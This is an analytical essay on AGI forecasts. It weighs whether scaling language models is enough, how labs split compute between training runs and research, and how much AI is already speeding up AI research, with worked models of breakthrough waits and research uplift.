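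Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong route. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He proposes systems that learn by observing the world and predicting an abstract description of what happens next, instead of the next word. Gary Marcus doubts that any form of deep learning can reach human-level AI by itself, and wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

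Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a surprising member of this group because supporters of scaling often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argued that general methods with lots of computation beat hand-built human knowledge. As Patel paraphrases his objection, a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet, though Patel admits that Sutton might put it differently.

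Sarma and colleagues associate the belief that scaling is enough with AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the belief that AI needs new ideas with AGI in the 2030s to the 2050s or later. But Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, so someone can think new ideas are necessary and still expect them soon.

The border between the first two positions is also unclear. OpenAI's o3 predicted text no better than GPT-4o but was far more capable, because OpenAI had trained it to reason by reinforcement learning. Amodei would describe that training as scaling with a second objective, but someone else could see it as the kind of new idea that Hassabis said was missing.

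There is little direct evidence that scaling is failing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's long-running AI100 study concluded in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits. Yet the loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than in the years before. Better methods may explain much of that, so it doesn't prove that compute alone would have been enough, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaling has stopped working. The case against scaling therefore depends mostly on what today's models can't do.

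### The abilities that AI lacks

The lists differ, but five abilities come up repeatedly.

| Ability | What it means | What current systems do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Getting better at a job by doing it, and staying better | Adapt to what is in the current session, while the model's settings stay as training left them |
| Long-term memory | Recalling particular events and facts months later | Save notes and look them up |
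| Long-term planning | Breaking a distant goal into smaller ones and revising them as things change | Write out a plan and follow it for hours or days |
| A model of the physical world | Predicting what objects will do, including in response to one's own actions | Infer physics from text, images and video |
| Original hypotheses | Thinking of a question or theory worth testing | Recombine known ideas to answer questions that people have posed |

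Long-term memory and continual learning are easy to confuse. A building inspector who remembers a particular house is using long-term memory. If inspecting 500 houses has made her better at judging cracks, she has learned continually, even if she can no longer tell those houses apart.

Amodei thinks a long session may replace much of continual learning. He says models can take in about a million tokens at once and are very good at learning within that space. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. An employee who reads, hears and says 30,000 words a day would fill that in 25 days, and would then have to condense or forget. A month is long enough to learn the basics of many jobs but not to become an expert.

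ARC-AGI-3 partly supports Amodei's view. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly when it kept its earlier reasoning, which shows that learning within a session works. But it scored much lower when it had only its own notes, which suggests that notes are a poor substitute for memory. The benchmark's games are also far shorter than a job.

Models seem to plan best when a precise target already exists, as in Epoch's MirrorCode tests, where they rebuild existing programs. When Normal Tech's agents had to plan open-ended research, they gave up their most ambitious aims early.

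The physical world is harder to learn about from text, because writers leave out what every reader already knows. In its report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) adds that passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act, though it considers a body sufficient, but not strictly necessary, for learning what causes what. Progress here is slower than in mathematics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. AGI doesn't need to be able to fold laundry, but to judge a crack as a building inspector does, it would need some understanding of how weight moves through a wall.

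Hassabis's test for original hypotheses is whether AI could invent the game of Go, or discover relativity from the information Einstein had. This year's proofs don't meet it. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote this autumn that there was "very little evidence" that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Even the insights OpenAI's researchers credited to Codex helped with a problem people had set.

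Original ideas are also hard to train for. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel discussed with Sanderson, a mathematics educator, how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one. Reinforcement learning needs a score much sooner.

The poor generalisation that Sutskever complains about may underlie several of these gaps. Our imaginary employee would take in about 220 million words in 20 years, while models train on trillions of tokens, which is thousands of times as much text. Amodei accepts that this difference is a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. He argues that people start with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a model starts from random settings, so training has to do some of evolution's work as well. If he is right, this long training happens once and the model can then learn quickly, but if Sutskever is right, the model will keep needing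 far more practice than a person at each new kind of work.

### The AAAI survey

The most widely cited evidence that researchers doubt scaling comes from the same AAAI report. AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

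The 76% probably represents far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, 76% would be between about 110 and 200 people.

News reports also changed the meaning of the result. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it as a judgment on scaling large language models, though the question covered every current approach. Digital Journal treated it as support for LeCun, but someone who agreed with Hassabis that AGI needs scaling plus two new ideas would also have answered "unlikely". The question didn't cover whether current methods were a useful part of the solution, or how long the missing part would take to find.

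Another of the survey's results looks less plausible now. 61.8% of respondents said that at least half of a system would have to use symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, to reach human-level reasoning. But an OpenAI language model has since found the Navier–Stokes proof, and symbolic software only checked it afterwards.

Opinion seems to have shifted since then. In October's Cybernews survey, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough and 26.2% said they might be, according to Playtech. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, and with only 103 respondents, the 52.4% figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Even so, the change of wording is unlikely to explain the entire drop from 76%.

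### Whether missing abilities keep turning up

Supporters of scaling argue that models will gain the abilities they still lack in the same way they gained earlier ones. Critics have often named an ability that language models would never have, and developers have then achieved it using more compute and fairly modest changes. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes the progress in mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve school competition problems in 2024, won olympiad gold in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

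Hassabis's January 2025 list of five items allows a fair test because he made it before the results were in. AI systems can now reason, at least in mathematics and programming. Their planning and consistency have improved but still fail in important cases. Developers have workarounds for the lack of long-term memory. Systems have barely begun to invent hypotheses, which Hassabis treated as his benchmark for AGI. One clear success in under two years is good progress, but much less than the progress in mathematics alone suggests.

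Those steps are also all in one subject, where developers can generate practice problems with known solutions. The other items remain on the list partly because this technique doesn't easily apply to them, so the earlier successes are a biased sample.

The argument also has to work for every remaining ability, since AGI needs them all. If each of the other four has a 70% chance of arriving through scaling within five years, and they are independent, the chance of getting all four is 24% (0.7⁴). If they all depend on one thing, such as better generalisation, the chance stays at 70%. The 70% is an invented number, but the chance of getting all four depends heavily on whether the abilities share a cause.

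Predictions that AI will never do some task have a bad record, but so do predictions that any AI able to do it would be generally intelligent. Three years before their 2026 conversation, Patel asked Sanderson whether AI that could win olympiad gold wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark, an answer Patel now calls wise.

The record counts most strongly against the view that current methods are the wrong route, because LeCun's and Marcus's criticisms gave little reason to expect AI's mathematical results in 2026. It is less useful for choosing between Amodei's and Hassabis's views, because models' ability to reason came from both a change in training and a great deal of compute.

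### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel had been one of the best-known advocates of the view that a lack of continual learning was holding AI back. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he called it a huge bottleneck. He predicted that there would be warning before the problem was solved, because companies release innovations quickly and would put out a broken early version first. Once continual learning worked, he thought, progress could be very fast, since copies of one model could pool what they had learned in every job.

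In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also argues that if companies were close to a system that learned as people do, it would be pointless to train today's models in one skill after another. Companies are still training models this way, which suggests they are not close, but a company that expected such a system in three years would still want products to sell in the meantime.

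On 13 November 2026 he announced that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as next year. He means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is about as demanding as TED-AI and more so than AGI. Earlier in the year he would have said that it was at least the better part of a decade away. He was not alone, as many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic that month, according to thezvi. Patel's reasoning has four steps:

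1. AI is now extremely good at well-defined problems whose solutions software can check.
2. AI research consists largely of such problems.
3. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and will then pack many years of progress into one.
4. That progress will be general, so it will also supply the abilities that models lack.

Patel changed his mind about who would find the missing ideas, but he did not decide that models had learned to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

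For the second step, Patel contrasts AI research with mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so inventing a field such as topology matters more to them than settling a long list of conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, which they can measure. Even the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, may have needed less originality than it seems. Its central technique was already familiar, and Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining what they knew.

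Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that the hard part is defining a measure that a system can't game, and then building the data to go with it. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as loss on unseen text or how quickly AI masters a new video game. He also described a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

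The study helps answer half of Wu's objection by showing that improving data can be ordinary research work. But Patel's example of a good measure supports the other half. AI had nearly solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 by September, yet two months later Patel still didn't have his video editor. The games either don't measure the kind of learning he wants or measure too little of it.

He answers doubts about the fourth step with historical examples. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images and much else. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these also became useful elsewhere. Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about training language models, is less hopeful in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects AI to become a superhuman engineer within a few years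 and to make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think this will make models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks good ideas will become more valuable because AI can do more of the work of testing them, but people will still have to come up with them.

### How a need for new ideas becomes a date

Anyone who thinks AGI needs new ideas can turn that belief into a forecast by guessing how many it needs and how fast they come. Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs, and researchers can't look for the second until they have the first. Suppose also that each arrives at random, with the same chance in every month, after an average wait of *τ* years. The probability of having both within *t* years is

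*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*) × (1 + *t*/*τ*).

If each of the two breakthroughs takes three years on average, the mean total wait is six years, but the median is five because a few very long waits pull up the mean. Counting from December 2026, the chance of having both breakthroughs is 14% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031 and 85% by the end of 2036. If researchers could work on both at once, the median wait would fall to 3.7 years.

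The table gives the median wait, in years, for other guesses.

| Breakthroughs needed, in sequence | One year each | Three years each | Ten years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 36.7 |

The number is zero for Amodei, and the date depends only on compute. For everyone else, the real waits would be somewhat longer, because the model leaves out the time developers need to turn an idea into a large training run.

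The model also shows why even honest forecasts can move later or suddenly earlier. If each month has the same chance of a breakthrough, a year without one leaves the expected wait unchanged, so the predicted date moves a year later. Sarma and colleagues mention an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. Conversely, finding the first of two breakthroughs would immediately cut the median wait from 5.0 years to 2.1.

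Nobody knows how many breakthroughs AGI requires. A list of missing abilities doesn't give the number, because one idea might supply three of them and another might be unnecessary. Sutskever's diagnosis could mean that one very deep idea is missing, while Hassabis's list could mean anything from one to five. Researchers can usually tell what an idea is useful for only after trying it at scale.

The past rate of breakthroughs is also uncertain. People disagree about whether training models to reason was a breakthrough or a refinement, and on Douglas's account even the transformer was overdue. If a historian counted three breakthroughs in the past ten years, and they arrived at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait would run from about one year to 16. If AGI needs two more, the median wait for both could then be anywhere from two years to 27.

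Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next decade, because the number of researchers and the compute available to them have grown greatly. In effect, Patel now expects the same number of breakthroughs to come at a faster rate. If AI cut the average wait between breakthroughs from three years to one, the median time to two breakthroughs would drop from five years to 20 months.

Readers can't tell from a published date which assumption produced it. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He didn't derive it from this model, but it is consistent with expecting either five more breakthroughs at three years each or two at eight years each. After one breakthrough, someone with the first view would still expect to wait about 11 years, while someone with the second would expect to wait less than six.

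## Dividing resources between larger training runs and research

How soon new ideas arrive depends partly on how much AI companies spend looking for them, which leaves less for larger training runs. In December 2025, Hannah Fry, who hosts Google DeepMind: The Podcast, asked Demis Hassabis how the company's new Gemini 3 model could lead so many benchmarks when people had expected progress from scaling to stall. Hassabis said that the returns to scaling were diminishing but still well worth the investment. He said DeepMind put about 50% of its effort into scaling and 50% into innovation, and that he was betting AGI would need both.

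Hassabis didn't specify what he was dividing in half. He introduced the figure with "you can think of it as", which suggests a rough description rather than a budget figure. "Effort" could mean money, people or experimental compute (the computation researchers use to test ideas), and the split can vary widely depending on which is measured. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million a year each, and $4 billion of compute. If 500 of them look for new methods and their experiments use a fifth of the compute, innovation takes 50% of the people, 20% of the compute and 26% of the money.

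Scaling is also hard to separate from research. Before a company starts a very large training run, it trains smaller models to check that its methods will still work at the larger size, which is research done to support scaling.

### What companies spend on compute

DeepMind's budget is hidden inside Google's, but Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. According to documents that OpenAI showed investors, it spent $3 billion on training models, $1.8 billion on serving users and $1 billion on research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over multiple years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, Epoch combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

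According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of it. Epoch estimates that training the model took 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million.

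Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. The other 90% paid for research on new ideas, but also for test runs at various sizes, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Experiments' share of the calculations was probably lower than 90%, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their R&D spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A company behind the leaders might spend more of its budget on final runs because it can copy methods that others have tested. Only MiniMax's figure fits that explanation, and it depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for the company's video models, without which it would be about 12%.

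Newer figures for the leading companies show how they divide compute between R&D and users, but not between experiments and final runs.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about the same | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free access | at least 66% |

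OpenAI's $9 billion is a projection that Epoch AI cites, and the even split comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and include the company's own everyday use of Claude.

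These budgets are growing so fast that last year's split may no longer hold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year.

Compute also costs more than people. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute and about $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from compute. The two costs are becoming harder to separate because researchers now hand work to AI agents, which use compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

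AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that in 2027 a leading company would use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data and 5% to 10% for running AI systems as researchers. Even in this scenario, known for its fast progress, experiments would take several times as much compute as the AI systems that design them.

### Why research and scaling depend on each other

A larger training run increases the compute needed for research, because researchers want to test ideas on models close in size to the ones the company will release. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate how many full-sized experiments a company can run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. If the two are equal, the company can run one full-sized experiment, or 1,000 at a thousandth of the size if small results reliably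 predict large ones. If it then doubles its training run without adding research compute, it can run only half as many experiments at the same relative size.

If a company instead goes from an even split to a quarter of its compute for training and three quarters for research, it has 1.5 times as much research compute. Each full-sized experiment also needs half as much compute, so the company can run three times as many.

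Research can also replace scaling for a while. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it had found that more reinforcement learning improved a model with less compute than a larger pretraining run. Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably still higher once experiments are included, so the smaller final run doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI was cutting back overall.

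Commercial success with large models also pays for research. Hassabis told Fry that he had originally planned to keep AI in the laboratory for longer, and that the race to release products makes rigorous science harder. But the race has brought far more resources into the field, which he thinks has sped up progress.

### How much progress came from better methods

The value of research depends on how much past progress came from better methods. In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed to match a given 2012 result to about 1/22,000 by 2023, an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year. A later critique argued that the true total gain might be ten times smaller, because compute and efficiency had grown together and the analysis could not fully separate them.

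In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 because some of them solve the same problem.

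The researchers then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target, and 1/29 as much to reach a harder one. But the newer refinements to the transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

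Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times when they extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to divide compute between model size and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of only 2.6.

If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady series of inventions came from one, the transformer, which became more valuable as computing budgets grew. Its lead over the LSTM would have widened every year even if nobody had improved it after 2017.

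But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also left out gains from better training data because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. The period they studied ends before companies began training models to reason.

More recent evidence suggests that gains at small scale have been larger. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better methods cut the training time needed to match the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is again about 2.5 times a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain this gain, because GPT-2 was already a transformer, and growing budgets can't explain it either, because the target is fixed. Better data is a likely explanation, since Patel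 and Han found that it contributed more than better designs over the same years.

So progress in methods seems to come both from discoveries that work at any model size and from a few that help mainly in large models. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the proportions, least of all for reinforcement learning, where loss doesn't measure progress.

### How far researchers can replace experiments

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. In Whitfill and Wu's version, methods improve at the rate

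*θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*.

*A* is the quality of current methods, and *φ* reflects whether improvements get easier or harder to find as methods get better. *F* is the research effort, *λ* allows for waste when many people work in parallel, and *θ* is a constant. Research effort combines experimental compute, *K*, with the work of researchers, *L*:

*F* = (*γK*^*r* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

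The weight *γ* sets how much compute matters relative to researchers. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. When *σ* is high, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing better ones. When *σ* is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so adding researchers without adding compute doesn't help. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).

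Suppose compute and researchers have equal weights, both inputs start at 1, and progress is proportional to *F*. If a company doubles its researchers and *σ* is 1, progress rises to 2^½, or 1.41 times its old rate. If *σ* is one third, *r* is −2, and progress rises to (½ + ½ × 2⁻²)^(−½), or 1.26 times. As the company adds more researchers, their term shrinks towards zero and progress approaches (½)^(−½), or 1.41 times, so even an unlimited number of researchers would achieve no more than doubling them does when *σ* is 1.

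| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | Ten times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No limit |
| One third | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling both compute and researchers always doubles progress. Because the two have equal weights, doubling compute alone has the same effect as doubling researchers alone. The elasticity of substitution between them matters little for a company that wants to hire a few more people, but it matters a great deal for one that expects AI to do the work of a million researchers.

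### The evidence on the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity, *σ*, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If the relative price of compute halves, a company that wants to keep costs down will use 2^*σ* times as much compute per researcher. That is about six times as much if the elasticity is 2.58, but only 1.26 times as much if it is one third.

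Companies bought far more compute per employee, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other. But models were also growing, so experiments near the size of a company's largest models became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean researchers can't replace experiments at all.

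Counting experiments relative to model size seems more realistic, since a test that was informative for GPT-2 may be worthless for a model thousands of times larger. But the data for that version are worse, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments, as they measure it, the same every year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

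Epoch's figures suggest that the one-third assumption is far off, because OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs in 2024. This error would change the estimated elasticity only if the ratio rose or fell over the decade. The study also has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and its staff numbers include people in sales and operations. After allowing for errors in the data, an elasticity of one third is only about one standard error from −0.10.

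Most other work assumes an elasticity instead of measuring it. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) set it to 1 for its main results and then tested other values. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, November 2026) also used an elasticity of 1, with progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Increasing labour alone tenfold would then make progress 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion about Anthropic doesn't depend on the exact formula.

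*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution below 1 between different research tasks. The compute in its model runs AI researchers, and the paper leaves experimental compute for later work. This assumption therefore doesn't show how far researchers can replace experiments.

The elasticity may also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of experimental compute, human labour, data or compute for running AI researchers could each weaken the effect of better AI on research. But Eli Lifland suggests in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that a company with a vast supply of labour could switch to projects that need fewer experiments. It might then get more out of extra researchers than today's data imply, at least until it ran out of those projects.

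### When a shift towards research brings AGI nearer

Suppose a company divides its resources equally between training runs and research, then shifts to a quarter for training and three quarters for research. This shift can bring AGI nearer or delay it, depending on what is still needed to reach it.

If AGI requires two more ideas, one after the other, and each takes three years on average, the median wait is five years. If moving resources from training runs to research allows 1.5 times as many researchers and experiments, each idea takes two years on average, and the median wait falls to 3.4 years. But if AGI requires only training runs 1,000 times larger than today's, and runs grow fourfold a year, the wait is five years, and moving enough resources to research to halve the size of every run adds half a year.

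| What AGI needs | Median wait with half for training | Median wait with a quarter for training |
|---|---|---|
| Two new ideas | 5.0 years | 3.4 years |
| Training runs 1,000 times larger | 5.0 years | 5.5 years |
| Both | 5.0 years | 5.5 years |

When AGI needs both new ideas and larger runs, the shift delays the median date by about six months, because the ideas will probably arrive before the large runs do. But it also raises the chance of having AGI within ten years from 85% to 96%, because only a failure to find the ideas could delay it that long. A company that wanted AGI as early as possible could therefore choose a different split from one that wanted to be fairly sure of getting it within ten years, even if they agreed about everything else.

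The shift seems worthwhile because it gains 20 months and loses only six, but this is partly because the example lets training runs grow every year while research stays at a fixed level. If research budgets also quadrupled each year and produced ideas in proportion to spending, the shift would bring the ideas forward by only about three months. When a budget grows that fast, how it is divided at any one moment matters less than whether it keeps growing.

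The gain also depends on expanding researchers and experiments together. With an elasticity of one third, hiring 50% more researchers without giving them more compute would reduce the median wait for the two ideas only from 5.0 to 4.3 years. If the new ideas resembled the transformer, which helps mostly in large models, a company that had given its training runs too little compute might not notice how good the ideas were.

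### Whether the split reveals a company's beliefs

A company's spending is weak evidence of whether its leaders expect scaling to be enough for AGI, because every developer has to test its methods before committing to them. A company that thought AGI required only scale might put nearly all its compute into one enormous run, but no company with published figures comes close to doing so. OpenAI's share for final runs is low, but Z.ai has a similar share with less than a twentieth of the R&D budget.

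Dario Amodei is the clearest believer in scaling among the heads of the leading companies, yet most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less training compute than outsiders had assumed. Someone who thinks scale will eventually be enough can still prefer a smaller model today if it is cheaper to serve and ready sooner.

Commercial pressure can explain many of these choices. Epoch thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 with more compute, but that this would have taken too long with competitors so close. OpenAI's R&D spending nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but R&D's share of its compute fell from about three quarters to half because the cost of serving a growing number of users rose even faster.

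Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how many customers it will have, and shares all of it among training, research and users. Its roughly $800 billion of contracts are evidence that it expects to need a great deal of compute, but they don't show how it will divide that compute, because it could use the same chips for any of these purposes. Safety can also affect the split. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, the company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

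Spending that reduces a company's revenue today is better evidence of what it believes. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that the company won't let its compute for developing models fall below a certain level, even if this makes customers harder to serve, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. The company also says that demand exceeds its available compute, so holding to that minimum means giving up revenue.

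Even this has a commercial explanation, because customers switch to the best model as soon as it comes out and would soon leave a company that neglected development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with that plan would spend heavily on research whether its leaders expected AGI in two years or ten.

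Hassabis's half-and-half figure also suits DeepMind commercially. Just before giving it, he said that DeepMind had the broadest and deepest group of researchers, and that if AGI needed more scientific innovations, he would back DeepMind to make them. A company known for research benefits when investors and recruits think research matters. He may well be right that AGI needs both scaling and research, but his saying so is better evidence of what he thinks than the 50% figure is.

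If several companies published more detailed figures on their R&D spending and compute for several years, economists could estimate the elasticity from actual research budgets instead of assuming that research always takes a third as much compute as training. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of their R&D spending that goes to people, data, experiments and running AI for research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

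## How far AI is speeding up its own development

Most of the trends behind AGI forecasts come from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI now does a growing share of it. Faster research leads to better AI, which can do more of the research on its successor, so AGI could arrive sooner than the old trends suggest. Researchers call this process an intelligence explosion if each round goes faster than the last until AI far exceeds human ability.

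Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three steps. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort even though experiments also need compute, and the extra effort has to produce better AI. In a made-up example, if a 10% improvement in AI adds 20% more labour, which adds 10% more effort, which makes the next AI 8% better, the gains shrink with each cycle and eventually fade. If the same effort made the next AI 12% better, the gains would grow. A fading loop would still bring AGI forward, but by much less than a growing one.

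### From faster workers to faster progress

A company whose researchers work twice as fast makes progress less than twice as fast. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it, affects only research labour, and research is only one source of progress.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021 to 2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate the true gain. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the eightfold increase gives them an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, in a standard economic model.

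The estimated uplift is 2.75 if code is a poor substitute for other work and 2.9 if it is a good one, so it hardly depends on this assumption. If code is a poor substitute, researchers with a fast coding tool will spend less time on code. Producing eight times as much code would then mean that the tool made coding about 23 times faster, which freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time on it, and a fivefold increase in coding speed would be enough to produce the same amount.

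AI may also write more lines than a person would for the same purpose, or write programs nobody would otherwise have bothered with. If its code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, a shaky estimate from an earlier METR trial, the uplift falls to about two. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Kwa uses the production function from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these exponents, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5.

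Models also improve because training runs get larger, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out. If better methods account for a share *s* of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve *x* times as fast, where

*sx* + (1 − *s*) = 2.

If methods account for half of progress, *x* is 3, and if two thirds, 2.5. Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so the uplift has to be the square of *x*. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that it is between four and nine. The uplift has to keep growing because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She thinks it might have to be about ten after several months at the faster pace.

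| What doubles | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| One researcher's output | 2 |
| The speed of research, with no extra compute | 3.5 |
| The speed of overall progress, at first | 4 to 9 |
| The same, after several months | About 10 |

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an uplift of four from AI would help Anthropic as much as enabling its technical employees to work four hours for every hour that passed, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. An uplift of ten is worth far more than having ten times as many staff, because they would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of four in March 2026, but Greenblatt thought the true figure was very unlikely to be that high.

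### Why uplift is hard to measure

METR's best-known experiment, run in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR chose those tasks at random. Kwa notes that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

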